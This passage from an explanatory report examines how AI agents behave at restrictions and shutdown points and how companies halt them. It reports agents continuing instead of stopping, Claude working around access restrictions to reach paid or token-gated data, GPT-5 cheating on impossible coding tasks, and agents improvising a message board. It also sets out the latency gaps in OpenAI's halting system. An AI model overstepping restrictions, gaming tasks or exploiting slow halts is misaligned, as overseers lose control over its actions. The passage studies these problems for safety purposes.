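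The same audit covers 22 incidents, and in 13 of them the reports state that the agent continued instead of stopping. In one exception, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, failed because of a configuration error, and tried to give up seven more times. Its measured rate of safe stopping was zero, although it was clearly disposed to stop, so researchers should record attempts to stop as well as successful stops.

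Impossible tasks appear to be especially risky. In an incident at OpenAI, agents improvised a message board, and Bouke calculates that they were 47 times as likely to discuss a task that no model had ever solved as one that some model had. That ratio is per task, so it doesn't show how much the risk rose per attempt. When researchers let GPT-5 flag an impossible coding task for a human, its cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%. The option may have made GPT-5 more likely to stop safely, less inclined to try something improper, or both.

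### Restrictions and halts at the companies

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes similar behaviour outside designed shutdown tests. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping, for instance to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations, which lowers b but leaves a unchanged. The report covers the cases Anthropic found but not the times Claude met a restriction and stopped, so it gives no rate for either. In September, Anthropic had found that the models in several more serious security incidents kept to the exercises it gave them and sometimes tried to stop. This behaviour looks more like a drive to finish the task than an attempt to avoid oversight.

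OpenAI has concentrated on making halts fast and independent of the model's cooperation. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, combines contained environments with monitoring, and its *Control Room* describes the central system that stops research jobs. The system halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, much faster than the 15-minute average wait in Yan and colleagues' model, if one of their runs lasts a working day. But in 35 seconds, an agent that issued a command every two seconds could issue 17 more, and Nagaraj and Lee's trading agent would pass its borrowing limit in 20 seconds. The 35 seconds also doesn't include the time needed to notice the problem.

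Output also stops if Control Room itself stops working, much as in Holtman's design with signed messages. Under either design, an agent that disabled the system would cause the shutdown it was trying to avoid.
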